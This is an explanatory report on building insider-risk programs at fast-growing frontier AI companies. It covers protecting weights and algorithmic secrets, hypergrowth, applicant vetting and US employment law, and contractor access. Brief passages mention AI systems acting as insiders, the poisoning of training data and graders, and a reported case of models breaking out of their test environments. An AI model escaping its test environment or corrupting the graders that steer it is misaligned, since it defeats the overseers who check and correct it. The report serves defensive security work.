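# Building insider-risk programs in fast-growing technology and frontier AI companies

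## What an insider-risk program does and what an AI company must protect

An insider-risk program is the staff, rules and tools a company uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders. An insider is anyone with authorized access to the company's premises, systems or information, including employees, contractors and repair technicians with badges. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm, whether through malice, coercion or carelessness. Personnel security is the part of the program that focuses on people, through checks before hiring, oversight during employment and controls at departure.

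Many kinds of companies run insider-risk programs, but frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have an unusual problem. Some of what their staff handle every week could save a rival or a foreign state years of research, and some of it could make dangerous capabilities easier to get.

### Who counts as an insider

The word "insider" has two meanings, and the choice between them affects what a program is for. The UK government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to reserve it for a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. In May 2023 it switched to a definition that covers anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. Its research had shown that people also cause harm without intending to. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure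 Security Agency (CISA), gives nearly the same definition as NPSA's newer one.

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) keeps the older, narrow definition of an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Paul Martin once ran NPSA's predecessor, so this definition has expert support. But a program built on it easily turns into a hunt for a few bad people, and a company cannot know in advance who they are. *Ten Top Tips on Insider Risk*, a digest of Martin's textbook from the British research center CREST, warns against this "rotten apple" view because pressures at work and at home help turn people who were trustworthy when they joined into insiders. The broad meaning suits a program better because it covers the whole workforce, and most of the work it implies is routine, such as reducing permissions,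 making default settings safer, and giving people somewhere to go for help.

A malicious insider acts for gain or out of a grievance, like the employees CISA describes who steal proprietary data in the false hope of advancing their careers. A recruited or coerced insider acts for someone outside the company, such as a criminal group that wants help stealing intellectual property. A careless insider causes harm unintentionally, for instance by mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor.

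These categories can overlap in real cases. Martin and Mercer treat intent and outside influence as separate scales, which lets them account for an employee who never learns that a foreign intelligence service tricked them into helping. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Training and better defaults reduce mistakes but do little to stop theft. An employee who is being blackmailed may want a way out, which a confidential channel for people who think they are being targeted could provide. Martin and Mercer judge that insiders whom a capable outside party recruits and directs have the greatest potential for harm.

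### What an AI company has to protect

Model weights are the numerical values that determine how a trained AI model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. According to RAND's influential 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, a thief would otherwise need only computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

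Model weights are very large files, already terabytes for the leading models of 2024, so copying them takes time and shows up in network traffic. Few people have a legitimate reason to move them, and most uses do not require free read access to the full weights. A company can therefore keep the weights on servers, behind interfaces that let staff run a model but not copy it.

Staff use new models before release, sometimes in versions without the usual safety filters, so an employee could also misuse a model without copying anything. Anthropic's staff, for example, had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers separately count the people who can query an internal model, those who can fine-tune it, those who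 can access its weights and those who can use an unfiltered version.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train better or cheaper models, are nearly the opposite case. They matter because better methods substitute for hardware. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found no strong link between how valuable such a secret is and how easy it is to defend. Some of the field's most important ideas, such as the attention mechanism central to today's language models, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

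A researcher can memorize an idea of that size or photograph it on a screen, and software that watches file transfers will detect neither. The remaining defense is compartmentalization, which limits how many people hold the complete idea by letting only those cleared for a project see its information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle of their scheme. The experts they consulted worried most about human channels, including staff who talk too freely. That ranking reflects the judgment of 20 specialists, not a count of incidents, though it fits the nature of the asset. A stolen secret is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a well-equipped rival can use it in every later model, whereas stealing weights gives the rival only one model.

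Source code falls somewhere between the two. Engineers need it every day, so a company cannot restrict access to it as tightly as it can for the weights. A large codebase is also far too big to remember, so stealing much of it generally requires copying it, which can leave a trace. But code also contains algorithmic secrets. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' heads, and each form can leak in a different way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a newer route, in which an AI coding assistant with broad access to the codebase may show an engineer material from a project they aren't cleared to see.

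Conversation logs are the stored records of what users and an AI chat service wrote to each other. An employee who reads one without good reason harms the user, though the company may lose nothing it can measure. Reading a single conversation is enough to cause this harm, so alarms designed to detect bulk copying are of little use. A better control is to record each time an employee opens a log and why, and to have someone else check those records.

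Like algorithmic secrets, executive plans for launches, deals or financing are short enough to pass on in conversation. The people who know them include executives, assistants and outside lawyers, and CISA explicitly counts anyone entrusted with an organization's future plans as an insider. But most of these plans lose their value as secrets on the day they are announced, so restricting them to a short distribution list for a few weeks may be enough.

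An insider can compromise the integrity of training runs without taking anything out of the company. Delaney and colleagues describe how an insider could poison the data from which a model learns, or corrupt the training code or the automated graders that steer training. The effects could compound from one model to the next and be hard to detect. Tools that look for outgoing data are useless against this attack, which also resembles ordinary work because many of these employees change training code all day. The natural defense is two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, together with records good enough to trace a bad change to its origin.

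### How a conventional program runs

Martin and Mercer wrote mainly about AI systems that act as insiders, but they started from what organizations already do about human insiders. Their model of personnel security has three parts: pre-trust measures, which come before an organization decides to trust someone; in-trust measures, which apply once it has granted access; and foundations, such as governance and culture, which support both. In a conventional program, the pre-trust and in-trust measures follow roughly the order in which an employee encounters them.

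An insider-risk program begins with checks before hiring. The employer confirms the applicant's identity, looks for a criminal record, and verifies education and past jobs. It may also look for serious money troubles or known ties to hostile groups. These checks can expose liars and some infiltrators, but not people who have yet to do anything wrong. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders, in their narrow sense of the term, turned after joining. Known cases may undercount infiltrators, since an agent planted and coached by a foreign service is presumably among the hardest to catch. Even so, a company that puts all its effort into hiring checks is guarding against what looks like the rarer case.

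Next the company decides what each person can access, following the principle of least privilege, which gives people only the access their work needs. This helps whatever the motive, since nobody can steal, hand over or mislay a file they cannot open. The restriction weakens over time as people change roles and keep their old permissions, which is known as privilege creep. People who turn against the company also typically seek more access than their job gives them.

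Monitoring covers what people do with the access they have. Data-loss prevention software scans for sensitive data leaving the company and either warns about the transfer or blocks it. Behavioral analytics software flags activity that is unusual for a person or role. An alert from either is only a reason to investigate. Martin and Mercer concede that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of who will become a danger.

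Colleagues often notice things that software cannot detect, such as a change of mood or a sudden interest in another team's project. A program therefore gives them a confidential way to raise concerns, which they are unlikely to use if they expect a report to do lasting damage to someone who is just having a bad week. Most people will never do serious harm, so punishing someone at the first sign of difficulty is rarely right. CREST recommends a welfare approach, in which the company first tries to help the person with the problem behind the concern.

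If a report or an alert looks serious, security staff should investigate it with human resources and lawyers. Security staff can read the logs, but human resources will know if the employee was refused a promotion or is in a dispute, and lawyers know what the company may search and what it must preserve. CISA issued guidance on building joint teams in January 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* reports that the guidance says these teams should also include people from operations.

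The response depends on what the team finds. After an honest mistake, the company may only need to delete the stray copy and change the setting that made the mistake easy. After a theft, it cuts off access, secures the evidence and may go to the police or to court. In both cases, the company ought to change something about its defenses afterward. CREST complains that many bureaucracies identify lessons but don't act on them.

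The last step is offboarding, in which the company recovers a departing employee's access, devices and data. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted listed former employees among the routes to a company's secrets that even an amateur attacker could exploit, mainly because the company's own lapses open such routes. Bitter departures pose a separate risk, and CISA added material on them when it revised its general guide in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. No procedure can recover what a person remembers, which is a good reason to keep counting former staff as insiders, as NPSA and CISA do.

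A program that follows this order once and then stops changing will get worse. Martin and Mercer call insider risk "dynamic and adaptive" and personnel security an arms race, because people who mean harm are intelligent, know the defenses from the inside and change their methods in response. If a company starts blocking large uploads, a determined thief may send the data in small pieces or photograph the screen. Whoever designs a control has to work out what a person who knew about it would do next, and layer several measures, because any one of them will fail against somebody.

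The same adaptation makes success hard to judge. CREST points out that the number of known cases mostly reflects how well a company detects them, so a firm that has caught nobody may have honest staff or poor detection. Martin and Mercer add that there is limited evidence that many established practices work. The sequence above is customary and sensible, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### The RAND security levels

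How much protection a company needs depends on whom it expects to face. The usual scale, which RAND introduced in 2024, runs from SL1 to SL5 and rates a system by the attackers it can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, roughly one person with several days and $1,000 to spend. SL2 covers professionals who attack opportunistically, with several weeks and up to $10,000. SL3 covers criminal syndicates with budgets of up to $1 million, and insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money but much better access. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, roughly 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million. SL5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. For SL5, RAND says only that such protection "could plausibly be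 claimed", not that it is "likely". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets in 2026, so a company can aim at one level for its weights and another for its secrets. Both versions deal with theft, so a high level is no evidence that a company could stop an employee from sabotaging a training run or reading users' conversations.

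## How fast growth and open research culture widen the risk

A company's growth can weaken its insider-risk program even if the program's rules stay the same. In hypergrowth, when headcount at least doubles within about a year, many informal checks, such as a colleague noticing an odd request, stop working before anyone thinks to replace them. AI developers also tend to share research widely inside the company, so each new hire can see a lot of it.

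### How fast OpenAI and Anthropic have grown

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported both companies' 2023 headcounts. Tetley (2026) relays OpenAI's 2026 headcount from a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Anthropic gave its 2024 and September 2026 figures in its stock-market filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The figures in between come from Fortune (2025) and Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organization chart last updated in May 2026.

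| Company | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Tetley |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (plan) | about 8,000 | Tetley |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | EconoTimes |
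| Anthropic | December 2025 | about 2,300 | Fortune |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | about 3,000 | Palazzolo |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | about 5,300 | EconoTimes |

Anthropic's headcount in late 2023 is uncertain. Fortune's 2025 article puts it at around 500, while another Fortune article puts it at fewer than 200. The Information's figure of 300 is the most believable, since it dates from the time and matches what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a year later. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, Amodei described growth from about 300 people to 950 in under a year, after which the company deliberately slowed its hiring. But headcount more than doubled in 2025 and again in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's headcount also more than doubled each year, on average, between late 2023 and March 2026.

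A short formula converts growth into the share of newcomers. Take a company that starts the year with N people. A fraction a of them leave during the year, and the company ends it with g times as many people as it had at the start. The people with at least a year's service then number (1 − a)N out of a total of gN, so:

share of staff with under one year's service = 1 − (1 − a)/g

Assuming 10% annual attrition for illustration (a = 0.1), newcomers make up about 18% of a company that grows by a tenth in a year (g = 1.1), 55% of one that doubles, and 70% of one that triples. They become the majority once growth passes 80% a year. At these speeds, attrition affects the newcomer share much less than hiring does. If 20% of staff left instead of 10%, the share in the doubling company would rise only from 55% to 60%. If that company doubled two years in a row with 10% attrition, about 80% of its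 staff would have been there for less than two years.

Actual headcounts give a minimum share of new staff, whatever the attrition rate. Of Anthropic's 5,300 people in September 2026, at least 3,000, or about 57%, had joined since the previous December. If OpenAI reaches 8,000, at least 44% of its staff will have joined since March. Single offices can change even faster. OpenAI plans to more than triple its Dublin staff to 350, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). If that took a year, at least two-thirds of the Dublin staff would have joined within that year.

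### How growth weakens a program

People report odd behavior only if they recognize it as odd. If an engineer who works on a company's phone app asks in a chat channel for the notes on a training run, a colleague who has been there three years knows that app engineers never need those notes. Someone who arrived last month doesn't know that, and may not want to challenge a person who seems established. The company that grows by a tenth has about four and a half experienced people for every newcomer, enough to pass on what is normal, but the company that doubles has less than one, so newcomers learn much of what they know from other newcomers. Behavioral analytics software has the same problem when it compares people with their own past activity, because a new employee has none.

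Fast hiring also lets employees accumulate more access than they need. Managers want new engineers to have permissions on their first day, and working out which ones the job requires takes time, so they copy a colleague's. As engineers change projects, they gain new permissions and keep the old ones, a problem known as privilege creep. Nobody removes the old permissions because removing one that is still needed stops someone's work and brings an immediate complaint, while leaving an unnecessary one causes no trouble until someone misuses it.

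In a fast-growing company, access creep also spreads from person to person. Suppose an engineer starts with access to five projects, then moves twice and gains access to five more each time. The engineer now has access to 15 projects but needs only five. If managers copy those permissions for two new hires, each will start with access to all 15.

Open sharing increases the risk that each additional person adds. Flat research teams have few layers of management, and people start working together without asking a manager. Permissions based on the organization chart would hinder this, so the company leaves documents open to anyone with a staff account and lets people join most chat channels. It often keeps most of its code in a single repository, called a monorepo. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that this makes work across the codebase easier but doesn't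 isolate projects from one another as separate repositories do.

When every employee can read every secret, each hire adds another person who could leak it. If each of n readers independently has a chance p of leaking a particular secret within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 10,000, a figure invented for illustration, that chance would be 3% with 300 readers, roughly Anthropic's size in late 2023, and 41% with 5,300. The true value of p is unknown and surely differs from person to person. But the risk can grow this much just because more people can read the secret, even if no one becomes less honest.

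Anyone who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access. Plumb describes how researchers at the security startup Hacktron used a bug in OpenAI's community forum to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and used those accounts to reach the company's monorepo, all in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code.

Managers are often best placed to notice that someone has changed, but only if they knew the person before. If teams stay the same size, a company that doubles needs twice as many managers, so half of its management posts are new. Teams also split, and people get new managers. An engineer who grows withdrawn and resentful over nine months might report to three managers in that time, and each would assume the engineer had always been that way. A manager who was vaguely worried may never have written it down because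 the concern seemed too slight or unfair to record.

There is little public evidence for this last effect. Turnover among top executives, such as OpenAI's replacement of its chief revenue officer in August 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year*, 2026), reveals little about who supervises a researcher. The better reason to expect the effect is that companies split teams as they grow, which changes who supervises some researchers.

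### What Reuters reported about OpenAI

The most detailed account of open access at a frontier developer is a Reuters investigation from November 2026, which AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Reuters relied mainly on five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They also thought controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

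The five people's main example was the monorepo. They told Reuters that OpenAI stored most of its code there, and that anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-storage service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Some employees worried that a motivated person could find crucial information there.

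The monorepo was dense and complicated, which Reuters suggests may have deterred some would-be attackers. AI agents can now sift through that much material. Before, a thief who didn't know where to look had to spend weeks reading or ask colleagues, who might have wondered why. With an agent to do the reading, the thief can work faster and doesn't need to ask anyone, so the company has less time to detect the theft and colleagues are less likely to notice it.

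AI search tools can find much more than code. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in a conference room. They allege that the engineer also used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes another internal tool, for the security team, that can search company documents and employees' Slack and email messages.

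OpenAI told Reuters that its monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Another person told Reuters that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show that the program is working.

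Much of both accounts can be true, because the sources were partly describing the past and OpenAI was mostly describing the present. Keeping the weights elsewhere is a good safeguard against any engineer being able to take a model, but a weaker one for algorithmic secrets, which can sit in ordinary code and research notes. It also covers only "much of" the most sensitive work, and the size of the remainder is unknown. The Reuters account shows how many people could have tried to steal secrets this way, but not that anyone did.

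Earlier reports support the claim that staff had been warning for years. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, which became public through a New York Times report, republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). According to Newser, executives told the staff and the board but not the public or federal law enforcement, because no customer or partner data had been stolen and they suspected the hacker was a private individual. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him, but says his warning was not the reason. An OpenAI representative quoted by CryptoSlate disputed his account of the company's security and said the company had dealt with the breach before he joined.

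In a separate case, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who emailed top executives about weak security around model tests, months before models broke out of their test environments. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet release dates. The reports may share sources and don't prove every complaint right, but they make it hard to attribute the whole story to a few disgruntled staff in 2026.

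### Staff who work for a mission

Many people join an AI developer because they believe in its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to go public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and says that it must balance this against shareholders' financial interests. An employee who takes such a purpose seriously may be hard to bribe, but may also come to think that the company has betrayed it and then break the company's rules, feeling justified. Screening for debts or greed would not detect this motive. Whether mission-driven staff pose more or less risk overall is an open question, but a program for them needs to focus more on disagreements over principle.

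Employees also have friends at rival companies. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, and Palazzolo notes that several other former OpenAI employees work in various departments at Anthropic. People who spent years solving problems together now work for rivals and are supposed to keep secrets from one another. Few would send a friend a confidential file, but it is much easier to say over dinner, "We tried that and it didn't work." The speaker may not think of a failed experiment as a secret, though hearing about it could save the other company months of work.

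Some employees share information because they think it will help. A researcher who finds a way to make models safer may want every developer to use it, and may be right. But explaining the method can also reveal how the company trains its models, and the researcher may be a poor judge of what a rival could learn from it. Employees who worry about security can also end up in disputes over sharing. Aschenbrenner, who had warned the board about foreign theft, said that OpenAI fired him for leaking other information and for political reasons, according to CryptoSlate. A program that treats all such people as disloyal will misjudge them and probably lose the ones who would have raised a problem internally.

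### The case for open research

Openness speeds up research, partly by stopping people from repeating one another's failures. For example, if ten teams each spend two weeks on the same bad idea because they can't see one another's notes, the company loses 20 team-weeks instead of two. New hires gain the most, since they can read old code and past discussions instead of interrupting the few people who remember them. This is a problem for a company in hypergrowth, because it benefits most from open access when it knows least about the people using it.

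Open access also helps people catch errors. If only five people can read a piece of training code, the company depends on those five to notice a bug or tampering by one of them. Letting hundreds of engineers read the code makes theft easier but sabotage harder to hide. The company can keep much of this benefit while letting fewer of them change the code. Plumb makes the same distinction between reading and changing code for AI coding agents.

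Criticism depends on access too. A researcher can't object to a misleading safety test without seeing how the team ran it, and the people on a closed project may be reluctant to object if their careers depend on its success. At OpenAI, staff were able to warn that too much was visible to everyone partly because it was visible to them, but this openness didn't make management act on their warnings.

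How much all this matters depends on what a thief could do with the secrets. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told The New York Times that the company's technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands, though she said it might speed up a bad actor later, according to The Star. That was a reasonable argument for relaxed rules at the time, but it is much weaker now that models are far more capable.

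Even where openness is justified, the reasons apply mainly to people who can use what they read. Engineers and researchers learn from each other's code and find each other's mistakes. But by late 2025 Anthropic was also hiring what Fortune called "an army of salespeople, customer support engineers, and marketing professionals". Giving a new salesperson access to research notes adds another possible source of leaks and does almost nothing for the research.

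## Checking applicants and contractors

A company that hires fast has a few weeks to evaluate an applicant, and most of its information comes from the applicant. Hiring checks compare what the applicant says with outside records.

### What each check can reveal

The employer first needs to confirm that the applicant is the person named on the documents. US law requires every employer to examine documents showing a new hire's identity and right to work. This check catches crude forgeries but not someone who has stolen a real person's details, because the name, birth date and Social Security number are all genuine. To catch an impostor, the employer has to compare the applicant's face with a photo from a source the applicant doesn't control, and preferably meet the applicant in person.

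The next step is to verify past jobs and degrees. The checker should find each employer's phone number independently, since a number on a résumé may belong to a friend of the applicant. Many employers will confirm only dates and job titles, so the checker can catch invented jobs but will rarely learn why the applicant left a real one. These checks also won't show whether the applicant is bringing a rival's secrets.

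Criminal record searches mostly cover the places a person is known to have lived, and records from abroad are often incomplete. In California, where many AI developers are headquartered, the Fair Chance Act bars most employers from asking about convictions before making a conditional offer. To check for sanctions, the company compares the applicant's name with government lists, chiefly the US Treasury's. Common names produce false matches, and the lists won't include a spy with no public history.

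Applicants use a conflict-of-interest form to disclose outside jobs, investments, advisory posts and foreign funding. An honest applicant may not realize that a paid advisory role at a foreign university matters, and the form gives the company a chance to discuss it. The form relies on self-reporting, so an applicant can lie, but if the company finds out, it has clear grounds for dismissal.

People in sensitive roles need more thorough checks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting every position into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access up to custodians of model weights. Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for clearances but checked only against sources a private company may lawfully use. At the top two levels, investigators would also interview applicants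 and their references. References can describe behavior that no database contains, such as a habit of ignoring rules, though they may protect a friend.

Levels of vetting save investigators' time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a full set of interviews takes 20 hours per person. A company that hires 3,000 people would need 60,000 hours to interview them all, or about 30 investigators working for a year. If only the 150 hires in sensitive roles had full interviews, the total would be 3,000 hours.

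Checks also go out of date. Thiergart and colleagues would repeat them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and also when someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring raises a concern. If a person's circumstances change at a random moment, the next scheduled check is on average nine months away at the lowest level and six and a half at the highest, which is a long time if the change is a large gambling debt. To shorten the wait, the draft would also require staff to report some changes themselves, including foreign contacts from the third level up and travel from the fourth.

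### Applicants with false identities

AI developers already receive applications from impostors. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it has been and expects to be "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*). Anthropic reported this as something that had already happened, whereas companies often use such filings to describe risks that might occur.

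The best-known impostors are North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at US companies and send much of their pay to the North Korean government. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how these workers use stolen identities, AI-generated images and "laptop farms". A laptop farm is typically a house in the United States where an accomplice keeps company laptops running so that workers abroad can log in through them and appear to be connecting from an American address.

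In July 2024, KnowBe4, a Florida company that sells security training, published an account of its own case. It wanted a software engineer for its internal AI team. It interviewed the applicant four times by video, and the interviewers confirmed that the face on the screen matched the application photo, which was a stock picture altered with AI. The reference check found no problems. The background check found none either, because the applicant was using a real American's stolen identity. KnowBe4 mailed out a laptop, which started loading malware as soon as it arrived. Security software raised an alert, and staff isolated the machine within about half an hour. The company said it lost no data.

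KnowBe4's checks failed because they verified the stolen identity without establishing that it belonged to the applicant. Even the face comparison relied on a photo that the applicant had supplied. One cheap improvement is to have new hires collect their laptops in person and show identification, which would be difficult for someone working from North Korea. An accomplice with a forged document could still collect the laptop, so a company should also limit what new staff can access in their first weeks.

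One accomplice can help fraudulent applicants get into many companies. Christina Chapman helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies by running a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a federal court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

### Why checks seldom detect recruitment by a state

An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service under their own name is harder to catch than an impostor because their degree, past jobs and clean record are all real. Gekker and colleagues point out that standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Such checks can't identify contacts with foreign intelligence, money troubles that could expose an applicant to blackmail, or susceptibility to coercion.

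Often there is nothing to find when someone is hired. For example, an engineer's parents might live abroad, and three years after the engineer joins, a security officer might visit them and ask what their child does at work. No background check could have revealed that visit, and the engineer may have been entirely loyal until then. According to Constantin, Anthropic also warned in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

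Better screening won't close this gap. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from foreign agents. Requiring staff to report foreign contacts helps only if the engineer in this example expects the company to offer support rather than fire them.

### Why a company cannot copy government clearance

A US security clearance involves a much deeper investigation. According to Gekker and colleagues, investigators examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, among other things, and sometimes use a polygraph test. Lying can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. An AI developer can copy many of the questions, but it can't search intelligence records to check the answers. If an applicant names a former professor as a foreign contact, only the government may know that the professor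 recruits for a spy agency.

The company also cannot just send its staff to the government for clearance. RAND explains that an applicant must need classified information for official duties and have a federal agency as a sponsor. Most AI researchers meet neither condition, because model weights and training methods are commercial secrets, not classified information.

Employment law also limits how companies can screen applicants. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on them. Martin and Mercer note that a rigorous program may include psychological assessments, but the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids medical examinations and questions about disabilities before a job offer, and restricts them afterward. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that pays an outside firm for a background report must get the applicant's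 written permission. Before rejecting anyone over the report, the employer must provide a copy so that the person can dispute mistakes.

Selecting applicants by nationality can violate two US federal laws. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act (8 U.S.C. § 1324b) forbids most employers to discriminate in hiring by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. It also forbids demanding extra work-authorization papers from people because they seem foreign. Temporary visa holders aren't protected against discrimination by citizenship status under § 1324b, but Title VII still protects them against discrimination by national origin.

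Both laws have security exceptions, but these cover requirements that come from the government, not a company's own worry about spies. Title VII allows an employer to turn away someone who fails a national security requirement under a federal statute or executive order. Section 1324b allows citizenship rules that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to some foreign nationals inside the United States counts as exporting it, and the employer may need a license first. Employers may therefore check who needs a license, but the export rules don't permit a general preference for citizens.

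The company should base its questions on the role and ask everyone in that role the same ones. For example, it can ask all custodians of model weights about foreign contacts, but it can't ask only those born in China.

A nationality filter would also work badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company hires 3,000 people, 600 of them from a country whose spies it fears. Three of the 3,000 work for that country's intelligence service: two of the 600 and an American with debts. Rejecting all 600 would turn away 598 honest people and still let one spy in.

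An American developer that hired only Americans would give up much of the field's talent. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The sample came from authors at one major conference, and first degrees are only a rough guide to where people were born.

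### Proposals for clearance-like vetting

Given these limits, several groups want the government to help. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be enough against the most capable states, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in a proposed national program to protect AI systems. Gekker and colleagues cite Section 1627, a proposal for the 2026 defense authorization act, as an example of how legislation could set security rules, including on insider threats, for AI companies that contract with the Department of Defense.

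Gekker and colleagues describe two vetting models. One would extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles. The other would borrow parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Vetting people who don't handle classified information has some precedent, since the government already vets people for sensitive federal positions "with or without access to classified information", according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*.

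Formal clearances would let companies receive classified warnings about who is targeting them. But clearances generally require US citizenship, so the first model would exclude many of the people who now do the work. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict vetting can slow research, deter top talent and leave a company dependent on a few cleared people. Clearance also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

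Another objection is that if losing a clearance can end a career in AI, whoever grants clearances gains power over researchers who criticize the government or their employer. Any scheme would need published criteria and a way to appeal. Opponents can also question whether clearances should be a priority. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked adapted government checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of their ten most important measures.

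The second model looks better suited to AI developers. A narrow check on the few hundred people who can access model weights or change security systems would give a company the information it most lacks, and it would not have to exclude foreign nationals. What the government could tell an employer remains an unsolved problem. An innocent applicant could not respond to a warning that came without reasons, but giving the reasons might expose an intelligence source.

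### Contractors and vendors

A contractor may have the same access as an employee after much weaker checks. Some contractors test models, and others read users' chats. The vendor chooses and vets its own workers, and the AI company may see only the vendor's signed promise that it vetted them. Vendors also replace staff and hire subcontractors, whose names the AI company may never learn.

A reported incident at Anthropic in April 2026 involved a contractor of this kind. Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The Next Web describes the forum as a Discord channel for gathering intelligence on unreleased models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. Members then used the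 model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity work.

The many news stories about this all rest on Bloomberg's report, which drew on one unnamed person, documents, and screenshots and a live demonstration from the group. Together these are decent evidence that outsiders used the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Nobody reported that the group had copied the model's weights.

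A stricter background check might not have prevented this. Nothing in the reports suggests that the contractor used a false name or had a criminal record, and a check wouldn't reveal curiosity about unreleased models. The company would have had a better chance of stopping the group if it had tied each vendor login to a named person and an approved device, so that a shared password alone wouldn't have worked.

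Vendor checks still matter, and the AI company can write them into the contract. It can require vendors' staff to pass the same screening as employees in equivalent roles, extend that requirement to subcontractors, and reserve the right to inspect the records. For the most secure areas, Thiergart and colleagues go further and propose that a fully vetted employee escort every vendor and log what the vendor does. An escort is practical for a technician replacing a part, but much less so for a firm whose staff test models all day from another city.

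## Limiting who can reach weights, code and research

Some people who pass hiring checks will later cause harm, and a company can reduce that harm by limiting what each person can reach. The same limits help when an outsider steals an employee's password.

### Least privilege and access that expires

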